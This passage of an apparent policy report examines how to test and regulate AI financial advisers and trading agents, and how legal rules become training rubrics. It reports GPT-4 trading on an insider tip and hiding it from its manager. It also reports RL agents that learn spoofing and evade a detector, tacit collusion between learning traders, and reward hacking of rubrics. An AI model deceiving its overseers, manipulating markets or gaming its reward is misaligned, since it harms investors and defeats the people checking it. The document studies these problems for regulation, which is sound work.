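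Models can also base their assumptions on stereotypes. Mahajan (2026), in *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset*, had GPT-4o estimate the wealth, income and savings of invented Indian clients while advising them. Before giving any advice, it estimated 60.1% more for men than for otherwise identical women. GPT-4o is an old model, and the prompt required it to guess, so the result does not show how often a current chatbot would guess when it could ask the client instead.

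Models seem to be good at asking investors about their preferences when given that task. The laboratory study *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025) found that models mostly learned these preferences about as accurately as an expert human adviser. The personalised advice then improved investors' decisions, but only if the model had accurate information. Investors often could not recognise good advice, so they would probably not notice if a model had failed to ask something.

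### Does the advice change when it should?

A model could ask for the retirement date and then ignore the answer. A paired test like the one for loyalty can detect this, if the tester changes a fact about the client instead of the commission. For the man with the pension, the pairs might look like this:

| Change to the client file | Expected change in the advice |
|---|---|
| He retires in 20 years instead of two | More in shares |
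| He has three years' living costs in cash instead of none | The same or more in shares |
| A second pension will cover all his bills | The same or more in shares |
| He supports a different football team | None |

The table gives only the direction of each change, because competent advisers would disagree about the size.

The tester also has to allow for random variation. When Choukhmane and colleagues repeatedly sent GPT-5.2 the same prompt, the recommended allocation to shares typically had a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points. With ten runs of each version, a difference of up to about six points could be due to chance.

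Experiments of this kind show that models respond strongly to the client's stated risk tolerance. Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, gave four OpenAI models 1,000 invented client profiles and a menu of 20 investments. They fitted a simpler statistical model to predict the recommendations from the client details. Risk tolerance provided 88% of the predictive weight for GPT-4o's allocation to shares and 55% for GPT-5.4's. Income had very little weight.

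Ross and Lo object that suitability depends on a client's capacity for risk as well as their willingness to take it. The man with the pension might describe himself as a risk-taker, but he has no other savings and so cannot afford a large loss.

Newer models take more account of a client's time horizon. *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* (2026) tested GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 on 1,000 client profiles, five times each. The models chose between portfolios with 30%, 60% and 90% in shares, and both risk tolerance and time horizon strongly affected their choices. This is encouraging, but the profiles stated every fact clearly, which real clients rarely do.

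The three models still agreed on only 72.9% of the profiles. A 45-year-old man with a moderate attitude to risk and a 30-year horizon had an estimated 4% chance of getting the 90% portfolio with GPT, 17% with Claude and 37% with Gemini. Claude also took more risk with money for education than with money for retirement, while the other two took less. A paired test can reveal a disagreement like this, but someone with financial expertise has to decide which model is right.

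### When the client's answer is unreliable

A paired test assumes that the changed fact is true, which is a problem for risk tolerance because people often answer questions about it differently on different days. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) used a US survey that asked the same people the same question about financial risk in 2007 and 2009, and 41% changed their answer. The researchers then gave seven recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the details of 800 of the households, and changed only the answer about risk.

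When a person's answer had changed between the two surveys, the recommended allocation to shares moved by 24 to 35 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Repeating an identical prompt moved it by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. A model this sensitive would pass a simple paired test. But some of these people had probably not changed their minds, and a model that doubled or halved their shares because of one answer would give them unstable advice. The 2008 financial crisis fell between the surveys, so some of the changes were surely real. However, the models' advice moved about as much in a second set of data, in which people answered twice within six months with no crisis in between.

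Bakshi and colleagues warned the models that answers to the question were unreliable. The warning made most of the models steadier, but it also led them to recommend 22% in shares, up from 4%, to clients who had refused to take any financial risk. An adviser who did that would be overriding the client's wishes.

A follow-up question worked much better. In a test with 200 of the households, the models saw that a client's answer differed from an earlier one. If they advised immediately, the recommendation moved by 33.5 points on average. If they first asked about the difference and the client admitted to picking the wrong statement, it moved by only 1.9 points. When the client confirmed the change, the advice moved at least as much as it did without the question. The researchers supplied both the question and the clients' very clear replies, so the test does not show whether a model would ask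 unprompted. A regulator could still require models to ask about such differences before advising.

### Does the advice stay the same when it should?

The football team in the table should make no difference, but irrelevant details can affect models. *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* (2026) describes an experiment in which models saw images unrelated to the payoffs, then chose between a safe asset and a risky one. Cheerful images made them choose the risky asset 16.8 percentage points more often but hardly changed their estimates of how likely it was to do well. A tester who only asked for those estimates would have missed the effect.

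Changing the investor's sex or ethnicity is a more sensitive test. *The Worth of a “Wo”* (Foltyn and Olsson, 2026) changed only the word "man" to "woman" in prompts to 33 models, and the models recommended putting 1.8 percentage points less in share funds. The effect is small. If shares return three percentage points a year more than the alternative, a woman would have about 1% less in savings after 20 years. The gap shrank when the prompts contained more facts about the investor, which is another reason to make models ask for such facts.

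Much of the difference between men and women in real use comes from what they write. Choukhmane and colleagues randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to prompts that did not reveal the writer's sex. Women's prompts with the female label led to 1.5 points less in diversified shares than men's prompts with the male label. The content of the prompts accounted for two-thirds of this gap, and the label for one-third. A similar test of race labels found no detectable effect.

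Results also differ between models. In *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor*, Claude gave women slightly riskier portfolios than otherwise identical men, the reverse of the usual pattern. Gemini was a little more cautious with non-white clients, though the evidence was borderline. Prof G Media describes a much larger effect in a test of seven chatbots, where DeepSeek halved the recommended allocation to shares when the head of the household was Black. No single correction would fix all these models, so each needs its own test.

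Someone also has to decide which facts are irrelevant. Women live longer than men on average, so a woman's pension may need to last longer. Choukhmane told MIT Sloan that a model might be making reasonable inferences from a client's sex or repeating a bias from its training data. He also said that AI financial advice has no clear benchmarks. The suitability rules neither list sex or ethnicity among the client facts nor forbid advisers to consider them. Lawmakers and courts have settled similar questions. In 2011 the EU's highest court ruled that insurers could no longer charge men and women different prices, despite the difference in life expectancy.

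### Is imperfect advice better than none?

Strict suitability rules could leave the many people who have no adviser with no advice at all. Choukhmane and colleagues provide the best evidence for this objection. They simulated 1,000 people who followed GPT-5.2's advice every year from age 22. Nearly all of them invested in shares, mostly through diversified funds, and had more than $10,000 in savings by age 30. Many of the real survey respondents had saved very little. The advice was far from perfect, and made people cut their spending too sharply after losing a job, but it was better than what most respondents were doing.

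King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) reports that most of the AI models in a study were more cautious than professional advisers, which could cost an investor up to £42,000 for every £100,000 invested over 20 years. But human advice is also expensive, and the advisers' fees offset much of their advantage. According to Portfolio Adviser's *AI investment advice could reduce returns by £42k*, the study compared 190 advisers with nine AI services.

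This argues strongly against making models refuse, but only weakly against making them ask questions. Refusals would do the most harm to people who know least about money. Stanford's business school notes that in the survey by Choukhmane and colleagues, people with low financial literacy gave the chatbot less information about their finances and got less personal advice in return. If a test counted refusal as a safe answer, a developer could pass it by turning these people away. The test should therefore count a refusal as a failure whenever one or two questions would have made a useful answer possible.

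The number of questions should also depend on what is at stake. Someone choosing where to put $50 a month needs fewer than someone moving an entire pension. FINRA's rule already allows this, because brokers can leave out facts they can show are irrelevant. The rule also exempts general financial information and some model portfolios, as long as they don't recommend a particular security. Chatbots may not stay within that exemption. Fewer than 3% of the people Choukhmane and colleagues surveyed named a specific investment, but 7% of GPT-5.2's answers recommended products from the fund company Vanguard.

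### Who should write the test cases?

Financial regulators have already done much of the work needed to write these tests by listing the client facts and deciding what a firm must do when one is missing. They should also decide which facts advice must ignore, when trading costs should trigger a review, and in which direction advice should change between the two cases in each pair. Financial planners would have to help with the last of these decisions, because it depends on experience with clients. A consortium could then turn the decisions into thousands of test conversations, and should publish the cases on which the planners disagreed instead of dropping them.

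Cost is not much of an obstacle. The main audit by Bakshi and colleagues cost about $98 in fees for 47,264 requests. The planners' time would cost far more, but a regulator or consortium could reuse their cases for every new model.

Developers have to train models to collect information from users, but they should not decide how much is needed before a model recommends a fund. Every extra question makes a chatbot slower and more annoying, so a developer competing for users has a reason to require too few. The FCA could publish test results for general-purpose chatbots even if they fall outside its regulatory perimeter, but it would need new powers to make a developer act on a bad score.

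## How can market manipulation be defined for a system whose intent is unclear?

Unlike loyalty and suitability rules, which protect clients, the ban on market manipulation protects everyone who relies on a market price, even if they have never dealt with the manipulator. Some laws define manipulation by what the trader intended, and others by whether the trading was likely to mislead people. An AI agent can learn to mislead a market even if nobody at the firm running it wanted that, so a definition based on intent may miss it. A definition based on effects is more likely to catch the agent, but it is also more likely to catch honest traders whose orders look the same.

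### Purpose and effect in the law

Section 9(a)(2) of the US Securities Exchange Act (govinfo, *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*) bans a series of trades that creates active trading or moves a price "for the purpose of inducing" others to buy or sell. The purpose matters because any large purchase can raise a price.

In futures markets, the Commodity Exchange Act bans spoofing, which means bidding or offering "with the intent to cancel" before the order trades. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which enforces the ban, says in *Antidisruptive Practices Authority* (2013) that recklessness is not enough, and that a trader who cancels as part of a good-faith attempt to trade is not spoofing. But the CFTC refused industry requests to require an intent to manipulate as well.

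Article 12 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation defines market manipulation to include trades and orders that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price. The UK kept this rule after leaving the EU. The table compares the state of mind each ban requires.

| Conduct | Law | State of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a price through a series of trades | US Exchange Act | Purpose of inducing others to trade |
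| Spoofing | US Commodity Exchange Act | Intent to cancel |
| Disrupting trading as the market closes | US Commodity Exchange Act | Intent or recklessness |
| Buying above the best available offer | US Commodity Exchange Act | None |
| Trades or orders likely to mislead | Article 12 | None, though the trader can offer a defence |
| Spreading false information | Article 12 | Knew, or ought to have known, that it was false |

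Even before this regulation, the English Court of Appeal held in *Winterflood Securities v FSA* (2010) that a firm could commit market abuse under an earlier statute without meaning to mislead anyone. The UK criminal offence of creating a misleading impression still requires the person to have intended that impression.

### Two identical order records

Suppose two firms each order 500 wheat contracts at 10:00:00 and cancel four seconds later, before anyone has sold to them. The exchange's records of the two orders are identical. The first firm is a bakery that wanted protection against rising wheat prices but cancelled when a large customer withdrew. The second never wanted any wheat and placed its order to make demand look stronger.

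Under the US ban, only the second firm was spoofing. Under Article 12, a regulator can start with the order itself, which signalled demand for 500 contracts. But the bakery did want them when it placed the order, so its signal was true. So even under a test based on effects, whether a signal about demand is false depends partly on what the trader wanted.

The Article 12 defence also makes purpose relevant again, because a trader must show legitimate reasons as well as conformity with a market practice that the regulator has formally accepted. The FCA's *Manipulating transactions*, part of its Handbook, sets out factors for judging whether the reasons were legitimate, including whether the trader meant to induce others to trade. The bakery could produce its customer's email as evidence of its reasons.

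Suppose a third firm's AI agent leaves the same record. The firm's engineers trained it to maximise profit, and nobody told it to place orders it would cancel. There is no customer email explaining the cancellation and no written plan to mislead anyone.

### Whose intent counts?

Intent is easier to prove when a person writes a program's rules. In 2015, Michael Coscia became the first person convicted of spoofing in the US. The programmer who built his software testified that Coscia wanted some of its orders to act like a decoy. An engineer who trains an agent gives it no such instruction, and the records may show only that the firm asked for profit.

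A firm that saw its agent spoof in tests and used it anyway would have a weak defence. But a firm that never ran the tests might be only reckless, which is not enough for spoofing under the CFTC's guidance. The intent requirement therefore gives firms a reason not to examine closely what their agents have learned.

Agents built on language models can write out reasons for a trade, and prosecutors might want to use those reasons as they use a human trader's messages. In 2023 Scheurer and colleagues had GPT-4 act as an investment manager in a simulated firm, put it under pressure to perform, and gave it an insider tip. GPT-4 often traded on the tip and then hid this from its manager, although the prompt did not tell it to lie.

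*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) objects that the prompt supplied the role and the goal, so the experiment doesn't show that GPT-4 formed an intention of its own. The instructions also strongly affected how often it made the trade. GPT-4 is long out of date, so the experiment isn't evidence of what current models would do with an insider tip.

For insider trading, a regulator may not need to know what the model intended, because a paired test, like those for loyalty and suitability, can show whether adding the tip changes the trade. A similar approach might work for manipulation. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018), Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner propose, roughly, that an agent intends an effect of its action if, were the effect going to happen anyway, the agent would have no reason to prefer that action. This definition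 refers to the agent's goals and options, not to anything like a human mind.

A tester could apply this idea by running the third firm's agent in a simulated market where other traders cannot see its orders. If the orders no longer earn anything, their value came from influencing other traders. The bakery's order would still have been useful when hidden, because a seller could have filled it. The result would be evidence of manipulation but wouldn't prove it, since an honest trader may also display a large order to attract someone willing to trade. The test also requires simulated traders that behave much like real ones.

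### What an effects test costs

Trade associations told the CFTC that, without a requirement of manipulative intent, many honest practices would be "objectively indistinguishable" from the banned ones. They gave the example of a hedger who orders more than necessary to be sure of getting enough, then cancels the surplus. This can make demand look stronger than it is, but the hedger is not trying to deceive anyone.

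Such mistakes could be very common, because traders on electronic markets cancel most of their orders. As with guardrails, even a low error rate can produce many false alarms. If a regulator reviewed 10 million honest sequences of orders a day and misjudged one in 1,000, it would wrongly condemn 10,000 a day. Traders would probably respond by offering to buy and sell less, which would make trading more expensive for everyone else.

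How much harm each mistake does depends on what the regulator does next. A fine would be a serious injustice to the bakery, but a request for an explanation would take only a few minutes of its time. *Annex I* of the Market Abuse Regulation partly reflects this. It lists signs of manipulation that regulators and market participants must consider, but that do not by themselves prove manipulation.

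A regulator could make a firm stop or retrain an AI agent based on the agent's misleading effect alone, but fine the firm only with proof that it knew about the problem or was reckless. US law already accepts recklessness as grounds for liability when trading is disrupted at the close. If failing to test an agent counted as reckless, firms would no longer benefit from not checking how their agents behave.

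### Putting a detector in the reward

*Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) tested whether a trading agent could be trained to avoid manipulation. Byrd built a simulated stock market with just over 1,000 artificial traders and programmed one of them to spoof. A neural network then learned to recognise spoofing from sequences of 20 orders and cancellations. On about 520,000 new sequences, it missed one case of spoofing and raised 36 false alarms.

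Byrd next trained an agent by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to increase a reward. The reward was trading profit, less a small charge for each request to the exchange. Without any instruction to do so, the agent learned to spoof. Byrd then added the detector, which gives a score between 0 and 1, to the reward for profitable trades:

adjusted reward = profit × (1 − detector score).

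A profit of $1,000 with a detector score of 0.9 would therefore count as $100. In another version, the detector instead made the agent less likely to choose suspicious actions. The table shows average results, including those of the high-frequency traders that the spoofing agent mainly exploited.

| Agent | Detector score | Agent's profit | High-frequency traders' result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, with fixed rules | 0.000 | $517 | −$1,654 |
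| Learning, but unable to cancel orders | 0.000 | $405 | −$1,776 |
| Learning without restrictions | 0.755 | $61,764 | −$756,587 |
| Learning, with the detector in its reward | 0.072 | $19,987 | −$86,130 |
| Learning, with the detector steering its choices | 0.043 | $21,871 | −$83,964 |

Byrd concludes that the agents guided by the detector made a good profit without learning to spoof. Their scores fell sharply, but the other results are less reassuring. The guided agents earned at least 38 times as much as the honest ones, and the high-frequency traders lost about 50 times as much as they did when the agent was honest.

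Some of the extra profit may be legitimate, because the guided agents could place and cancel types of orders that the restricted agent could not. But because Byrd equates spoofing with a high detector score, the experiment cannot show whether the agents stopped misleading other traders or found ways to mislead them that the detector missed. Byrd acknowledges that the method can inhibit only behaviour the detector recognises, and cites earlier work in which a spoofing agent learned to evade a detector by imitating an ordinary dealer.

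In practice, the detector became the definition of manipulation, and it was based on examples of a single programmed strategy. Its false-alarm rate was very low, but at that rate, 10 million honest sequences would produce about 700 false alarms. Real traders vary much more than simulated ones, so the rate in a real market would probably be higher.

### Collusion without an agreement

Trading agents can also harm other investors without placing any suspicious orders. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market in which only two AI speculators know what an asset is worth. When one speculator trades heavily on this knowledge, it pushes the price towards the true value and leaves less profit for the other. The two would therefore earn more if both traded less heavily.

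Each speculator used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that keeps an estimate of how well each action pays in each situation. They could not communicate, and nobody programmed them to cooperate. The researchers measured collusion by comparing the speculators' profits with two benchmarks:

collusion index = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (cartel profit − competitive profit).

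The index is 0 if the speculators compete fully and 1 if they act as a perfect cartel. In a market with little random trading, it averaged about 0.75. Profits were only about 10% above the competitive level, but even a perfect cartel would have earned only about 13% above that level.

The speculators reached this result in two ways, depending on how much random trading there was. When there was little, they traded cautiously after a moderate change in the last price and aggressively for a period or two after a large one. This punished a speculator for taking more than its share, because its trades moved the price and triggered aggressive trading that lowered both speculators' later profits. When the researchers stopped the speculators from seeing the last price, the collusion disappeared.

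Heavy random trading made prices too noisy for this, but the speculators still colluded because of a flaw in how they learned. A speculator that traded aggressively and lost money through bad luck would stop trading that way, so it never found out that the loss was due to chance. Good luck distorted its estimates less, because the speculator repeated whatever had seemed to work and eventually learned how well it really worked. Both speculators became too cautious, and each profited from the other's caution. Dou, Goldstein and Ji call this "artificial stupidity".

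More collusion made prices less accurate and the market less liquid. In the market with little random trading, each speculator earned about 54 units, and the less informed investors lost about 108. Collusion accounted for roughly 10 of the 108, and the investors would have lost the rest even if the speculators had competed.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, while Dou, Goldstein and Ji themselves deny that there was any agreement, communication or intent. The objection is largely right about current law. They say competition authorities look for communication or shared intent, so this behaviour mostly escapes enforcement. But investors lose the same amount whatever the behaviour is called.

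It is harder to say what a new rule should forbid. Trading cautiously is legal and often sensible, and in the noisy market neither speculator reacted when the other became more aggressive. Article 12 may not help much, because holding back sends no obviously false signal. A regulator could still argue that the resulting price was artificial. Encouraging competition might be a better remedy, since adding speculators reduced the collusion. The simulations also differ greatly from a real market. They mostly involved two simple learners, which needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds of trading to settle on a strategy.

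### Harm that no single record shows

A reviewer can usually judge from one conversation whether bad advice harmed a particular client, but manipulation can harm thousands of people slightly, and the evidence may be spread across the orders of many firms. Suppose colluding agents cost the global share fund 0.01% a year. The man with the pension would lose about £18 a year on his £180,000, and nothing in his conversation with the chatbot would reveal it. Investors who together hold £100 billion in similar funds would lose £10 million a year.

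A guardrail with a financial misconduct category like Bloomberg's can flag a request for help with manipulation, but it can't flag an agent whose orders each look normal. A trading firm sees only its own orders, and an exchange sees only those placed there. To find a pattern across several markets, someone has to combine those markets' records and know which accounts belong to the same trader.

*Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey, describes unspoken collusion as a plausible risk when agents trade with each other repeatedly, and raises the same concern about herding as Mills. *Machine Spirits* (2026) tested 15 language models in simulated markets and found that markets with a mix of models could swing widely without any outside shock. Agents that increased their own profit sometimes made the swings worse.

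But similar behaviour is not always harmful. In an experiment in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), replacing random traders with language models brought prices closer to the asset's true value for all three model families tested. A rule against many traders using the same model would therefore be too broad. A regulator would need to test the agents together, because testing one alone could miss both the benefit and the danger.

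### What regulators are doing about AI trading

Some investors already let AI agents trade for them. According to Finance Magnates' *FCA's Landmark AI Review Lands After the Agents Already Arrived*, at least ten brokers and platform vendors connected agents to live client accounts in the first half of 2026, and no regulator had written rules aimed at the practice.

Older rules on algorithms still apply. The law firm Charles Russell Speechlys says UK trading firms must test their algorithms in simulations, assess their own compliance every year, and keep a "kill switch" that can immediately withdraw unexecuted orders. However, Linklaters' *FCA finds shortcomings in algorithmic trading controls* reports that an FCA review of ten trading firms found weaknesses in testing and in surveillance for market abuse.

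Regulators also worry about manipulation that no human directs. According to Mondaq, a legal news site, the FCA warns in a 2026 report on future risks that groups of agents could unintentionally engage in spoofing and collusion, and that current systems might fail to recognise new forms of such behaviour. A-Team Insight, a trade publication, notes that existing surveillance relies on identifiable people, their communications and their intent. Bulusu (2025) reported in *UK FCA pledges to deploy ‘responsible AI’ to fight market abuse* that the FCA's market oversight division promised in November 2025 to use AI to find complex patterns of abuse.

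The Dutch financial markets regulator, the AFM, considers the problem of intent more directly in *AI in Capital Markets* (2026). Like the FCA, the AFM holds that firms remain accountable for their AI systems. This establishes who is responsible for an agent's trades, but not which trades are manipulative. The AFM also accepts that sound models can interact to produce results that no participant could foresee or control, and asks whether supervisors need more powers to act when this disrupts a market. With such powers, a regulator could intervene without first finding a wrongdoer.

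Industry bodies have done less on this problem. *AI in Trading* (2026), from FMSB, a standards body for wholesale financial markets, reviews whether existing controls suit AI trading systems. But it excludes generative AI, according to The Full FX's *AI in Markets*, so it offers little guidance on agents built on language models.

### Who should define manipulation?

Financial market regulators are best placed to define manipulation, and the case for giving them that role is stronger here than it is for financial advice. The UK and US bans apply to anyone who trades, so a technology company cannot escape them by arguing that it is not a financial adviser. Regulators can also demand records from many firms and exchanges, and they have long experience distinguishing manipulation from honest trading. They would still need legislation to punish collusion without an agreement, which existing law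 mostly does not cover.

A model developer cannot see the whole market, so it should not decide which patterns of trading are harmful. It can train its models to refuse explicit requests for help with manipulation, and tell a regulator which trading firms use the same model. An AI agency could require developers to disclose this. A consortium could build the simulated markets that regulators need for testing, but trading firms that belong to it would benefit from a narrow definition of manipulation.

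The regulator also has to decide how much of its detector to reveal. If it publishes the whole detector, firms can use it to train their agents, which may then learn to manipulate the market in ways the detector misses. If it publishes nothing, honest firms cannot tell what to avoid. It could publish the legal definition and a set of examples for training, then check the finished agents with a second detector that it keeps secret.

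## How does a written definition become a training objective?

Training adjusts the numbers inside a model so that some answers become more likely and others less likely. To train a model on a definition of harm, a developer needs either a score for each answer or text for the model to imitate. Developers have four main ways to turn a sentence such as "recommend only what suits this client" into scores or example text, and they often combine them.

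| Route | What the sentence becomes | Who decides what "suits" means in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences | Choices between pairs of answers | Whoever makes the choices |
| Rubric | Criteria worth points | Whoever writes the criteria and sets the points |
| Specification | A text that the model learns and reasons from | Whoever or whatever grades answers against the text |
| Documents and worked cases | Explanations and examples to imitate | Whoever writes or edits them |

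### Choosing between two answers

In learning from preferences, a person or a model reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. For the man with the pension, one answer might recommend the share fund at once, and the other might first ask when he plans to retire. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. It gives every answer a score, usually so that

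probability of choosing A over B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A)).

Finally, the developer trains the chatbot to write answers that score highly.

At first, human raters made most of these choices. In 2022 Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, in which a model made many of them by judging which of the two answers better followed a written principle. "Recommend only what suits this client" could have been one of those principles. Claude's original constitution drew on sources as varied as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, 2026), so a line from the FCA Handbook would have fit too.

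The scores reflect how often raters agree, not how much harm an answer does. If nine in ten choices favour the answer that asks about retirement, its score will be about 2.2 higher, because ln 9 ≈ 2.2. If nine in ten choices also favour a neatly formatted answer over an untidy one, the gap will be the same, although untidiness does the client no harm. If the raters can't tell that a fund is unsuitable, they will split evenly and the gap will be zero. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Rubrics as Rewards* that reward models tend to pick up superficial features such as length and formatting.

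### Turning the sentence into points

A rubric divides the sentence into criteria that a grader, usually another language model, can check one at a time. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), this extends reinforcement learning to tasks with no checkable answer. Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, a test of AI models on finance and law, score each answer as follows:

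score = points earned, including penalties ÷ maximum positive points.

Suppose a group of advisers writes four criteria for the pension question:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Asks about emergency savings | +5 |
| States the time horizon | +3 |
| States the costs | +2 |
| Recommends an unsuitable product | −8 |

The maximum is 10 points. An answer that meets the three positive criteria and recommends nothing unsuitable scores 10 ÷ 10, or 1. An answer that states the horizon and the costs but recommends the unsuitable fund scores (3 + 2 − 8) ÷ 10, or −0.3.

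Without the first and last criteria, both answers earn five points out of five and so score 1. The two remaining criteria are sensible and the grader has made no mistake, but the rubric no longer counts unsuitable advice as harm. Whoever writes the rubric therefore defines harm, even if a regulator wrote the sentence the rubric is based on.

The effect on training is easy to calculate for GRPO, a widely used method of reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same question, and the developer works out an "advantage" for each:

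advantage = (score − group's average score) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The table shows a group of four.

| Answer | Score with all four criteria | Advantage | Score with two criteria | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meets the three positive criteria | 1.0 | +1.4 | 1.0 | +0.6 |
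| States horizon and costs, recommends nothing | 0.5 | +0.4 | 1.0 | +0.6 |
| Refuses to discuss pensions | 0.0 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −1.7 |
| States horizon and costs, recommends the unsuitable fund | −0.3 | −1.2 | 1.0 | +0.6 |

With the shorter rubric, training encourages the unsuitable recommendation just as much as the good answer. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar problem in practice. A trained model scored higher than its original version on the rubric but lost when strong graders compared the two without the rubric, because qualities missing from the rubric had got worse.

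Wording a penalty positively changes only the scale of the scores, so the advantages in GRPO stay the same. Gunjal and colleagues use positive wording, under which "avoids recommending an unsuitable product" would be worth +8 and the maximum would be 18. A refusal would then score 8 ÷ 18, or 0.44, instead of 0, and the unsuitable recommendation would score 5 ÷ 18, or 0.28, instead of −0.3.

### How large should the penalty be?

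The size of a penalty matters. An answer that meets all three positive criteria but recommends the unsuitable fund scores (10 − 8) ÷ 10, or 0.2, which is higher than the score for a refusal. But under a suitability rule, asking good questions and explaining the costs cannot make up for an unsuitable recommendation.

A single penalty counts for less in a long rubric. Akyürek and colleagues cap each penalty at 10 points, and their typical finance rubric has 16 criteria. If the positive criteria were worth 80 points in total, the largest penalty would lower the score by only 0.125.

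Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) object to average scores for a related reason: an answer can earn scattered points while leaving out key safety checks. In *ClinConsensus*, their Chinese medical test from the technology company Alibaba, each case has 30 criteria, and an answer earns no credit until it meets ten. They chose ten because doctors' own answers met roughly that many on average. However, all 30 criteria count equally, so an answer can pass the threshold without the most important check. Zheng and colleagues leave penalties for unsafe advice to future work.

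A developer could instead give every unsuitable recommendation the same failing score, which is closer to how the law works. But models learn poorly from pass-or-fail rewards. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, a paper from the fund company Vanguard, explain why. If every answer in a group passes or every answer fails, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing. For a model that passes with probability *p* and writes *G* answers at a time, the chance of this is

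*p*^*G* + (1 − *p*)^*G*.

If a model passes a task one time in ten and training samples eight responses at a time, there is about a 43% chance that all eight fail. When training scores each response relative to the others in its group, a group that all fails provides no signal, so the model gets the least training signal on the tasks it usually fails.

A fairly simple way to satisfy both the lawyer and the engineer is to make the penalty larger than all the positive points combined. With a penalty of −11 instead of −8, the most thorough answer that recommends an unsuitable fund scores −0.1, below a refusal, and a careless one scores −0.6. Every unsuitable recommendation now ranks below every other answer in the example, but the scores still differ enough for the model to learn from them. A person needs financial knowledge to recognise an unsuitable fund, but not to set the penalty.

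### What doctors wrote for HealthBench

Medicine has the largest public rubric of this kind. OpenAI built HealthBench with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. HealthBench has 5,000 realistic conversations and 48,562 criteria.

The physicians often disagreed about whether an answer met a criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of the physicians' judgements and found a split in 22.5% of cases. The identity of the doctor explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so differences in strictness were not the main reason. The choice of criterion explained 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case or on chance. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI used as a grader, agreed with the physicians about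 as well as they agreed with each other, so replacing it with a single doctor would probably not have made the scores much more consistent.

The doctors disagreed most, in 30% of cases, over whether an answer had sought enough context. This is a problem for anyone writing a suitability rubric, because the pension chatbot's mistake was failing to seek enough context. Borgohain and Mariathas also found that the odds of disagreement more than doubled when the conversation lacked information or was ambiguously worded, while genuine medical uncertainty made no detectable difference. A regulator that commissioned pension cases could therefore reduce disagreement by stating clearly what the client has told the chatbot. The gain would be modest, because missing information and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of the variation.

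*GAPS* (2025) makes a more basic objection: the physicians wrote and weighted HealthBench's criteria without a transparent rationale or any formal link to medical evidence. Later figures for HealthBench Professional, a 2026 test built around clinicians' work, answer part of this. *Position* (2026), a paper on medical AI, compared its 1,135 criteria with the relevant clinical guidelines, using a language model and some manual checks. After setting aside 150 criteria on matters such as formatting, it found that

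- 881 had support in a guideline
- 67 did not appear in the guideline cited
- 28 contradicted the guideline
- 9 concerned questions on which the guideline itself reported no consensus or a gap in the evidence.

Guidelines support about 89% of the clinical criteria, but they rarely specify the weights, such as how many points a model should lose for missing a warning. Although there are only 28 contradictions, they are serious, because a developer who trained on them would teach the model to depart from the guidelines. Some of the physicians may have been right and the guidelines out of date, but someone with authority over medical practice should decide that.

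Rubrics can also require more than a good professional would write. The doctors' own answers in the study by Zheng and colleagues met only 34% of the criteria. On HealthBench Professional, GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's product for clinicians scored 59.0, and physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7, according to Becker's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*. The model covered more of what the physicians who wrote the criteria wanted. A developer who trains on a rubric that rewards coverage will get a model that covers many points, but a saver might prefer an adviser who asks the two questions that matter to one who covers 30 points.

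### What lawyers and finance professionals wrote for PRBench

Akyürek and colleagues work at Scale AI, which supplies AI developers with training data. They recruited 182 professionals, who wrote 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria. The lawyers needed a law degree. The finance contributors needed a master's degree, a CFA qualification or at least six years' experience, so some may never have held a licence to advise clients. Scale AI checked the contributors' CVs and ran its own qualification tests.

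The leading models of late 2025 scored about 0.5 in both professions. They did better at following instructions and giving practical help than at showing how they had reached a conclusion. The benchmark is only partly about clients, since the person asking is an expert in 74% of the finance tasks. In one sample task, the person asks how a bank could keep enough liquid assets during a market shock, and the model earns 10 points for correctly defining a ratio.

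The finance criteria fall into seven categories, and neither suitability nor loyalty is one of them. A criterion about asking when the client will retire would probably count as "handling uncertainty", and one about tailoring the answer to the client as "instruction following". A model could therefore improve its overall score a good deal without getting any better at meeting the duty that the pension chatbot failed to meet.

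A separate group of experts reviewed the criteria and accepted 93.9% of them. They judged whether each criterion was accurate, relevant and well constructed, which works well for finding bad criteria but not for finding missing ones. They would have accepted both criteria in the pension rubric. To find what was missing, a reviewer would need to start from the duty and check which breaches the rubric doesn't penalise.

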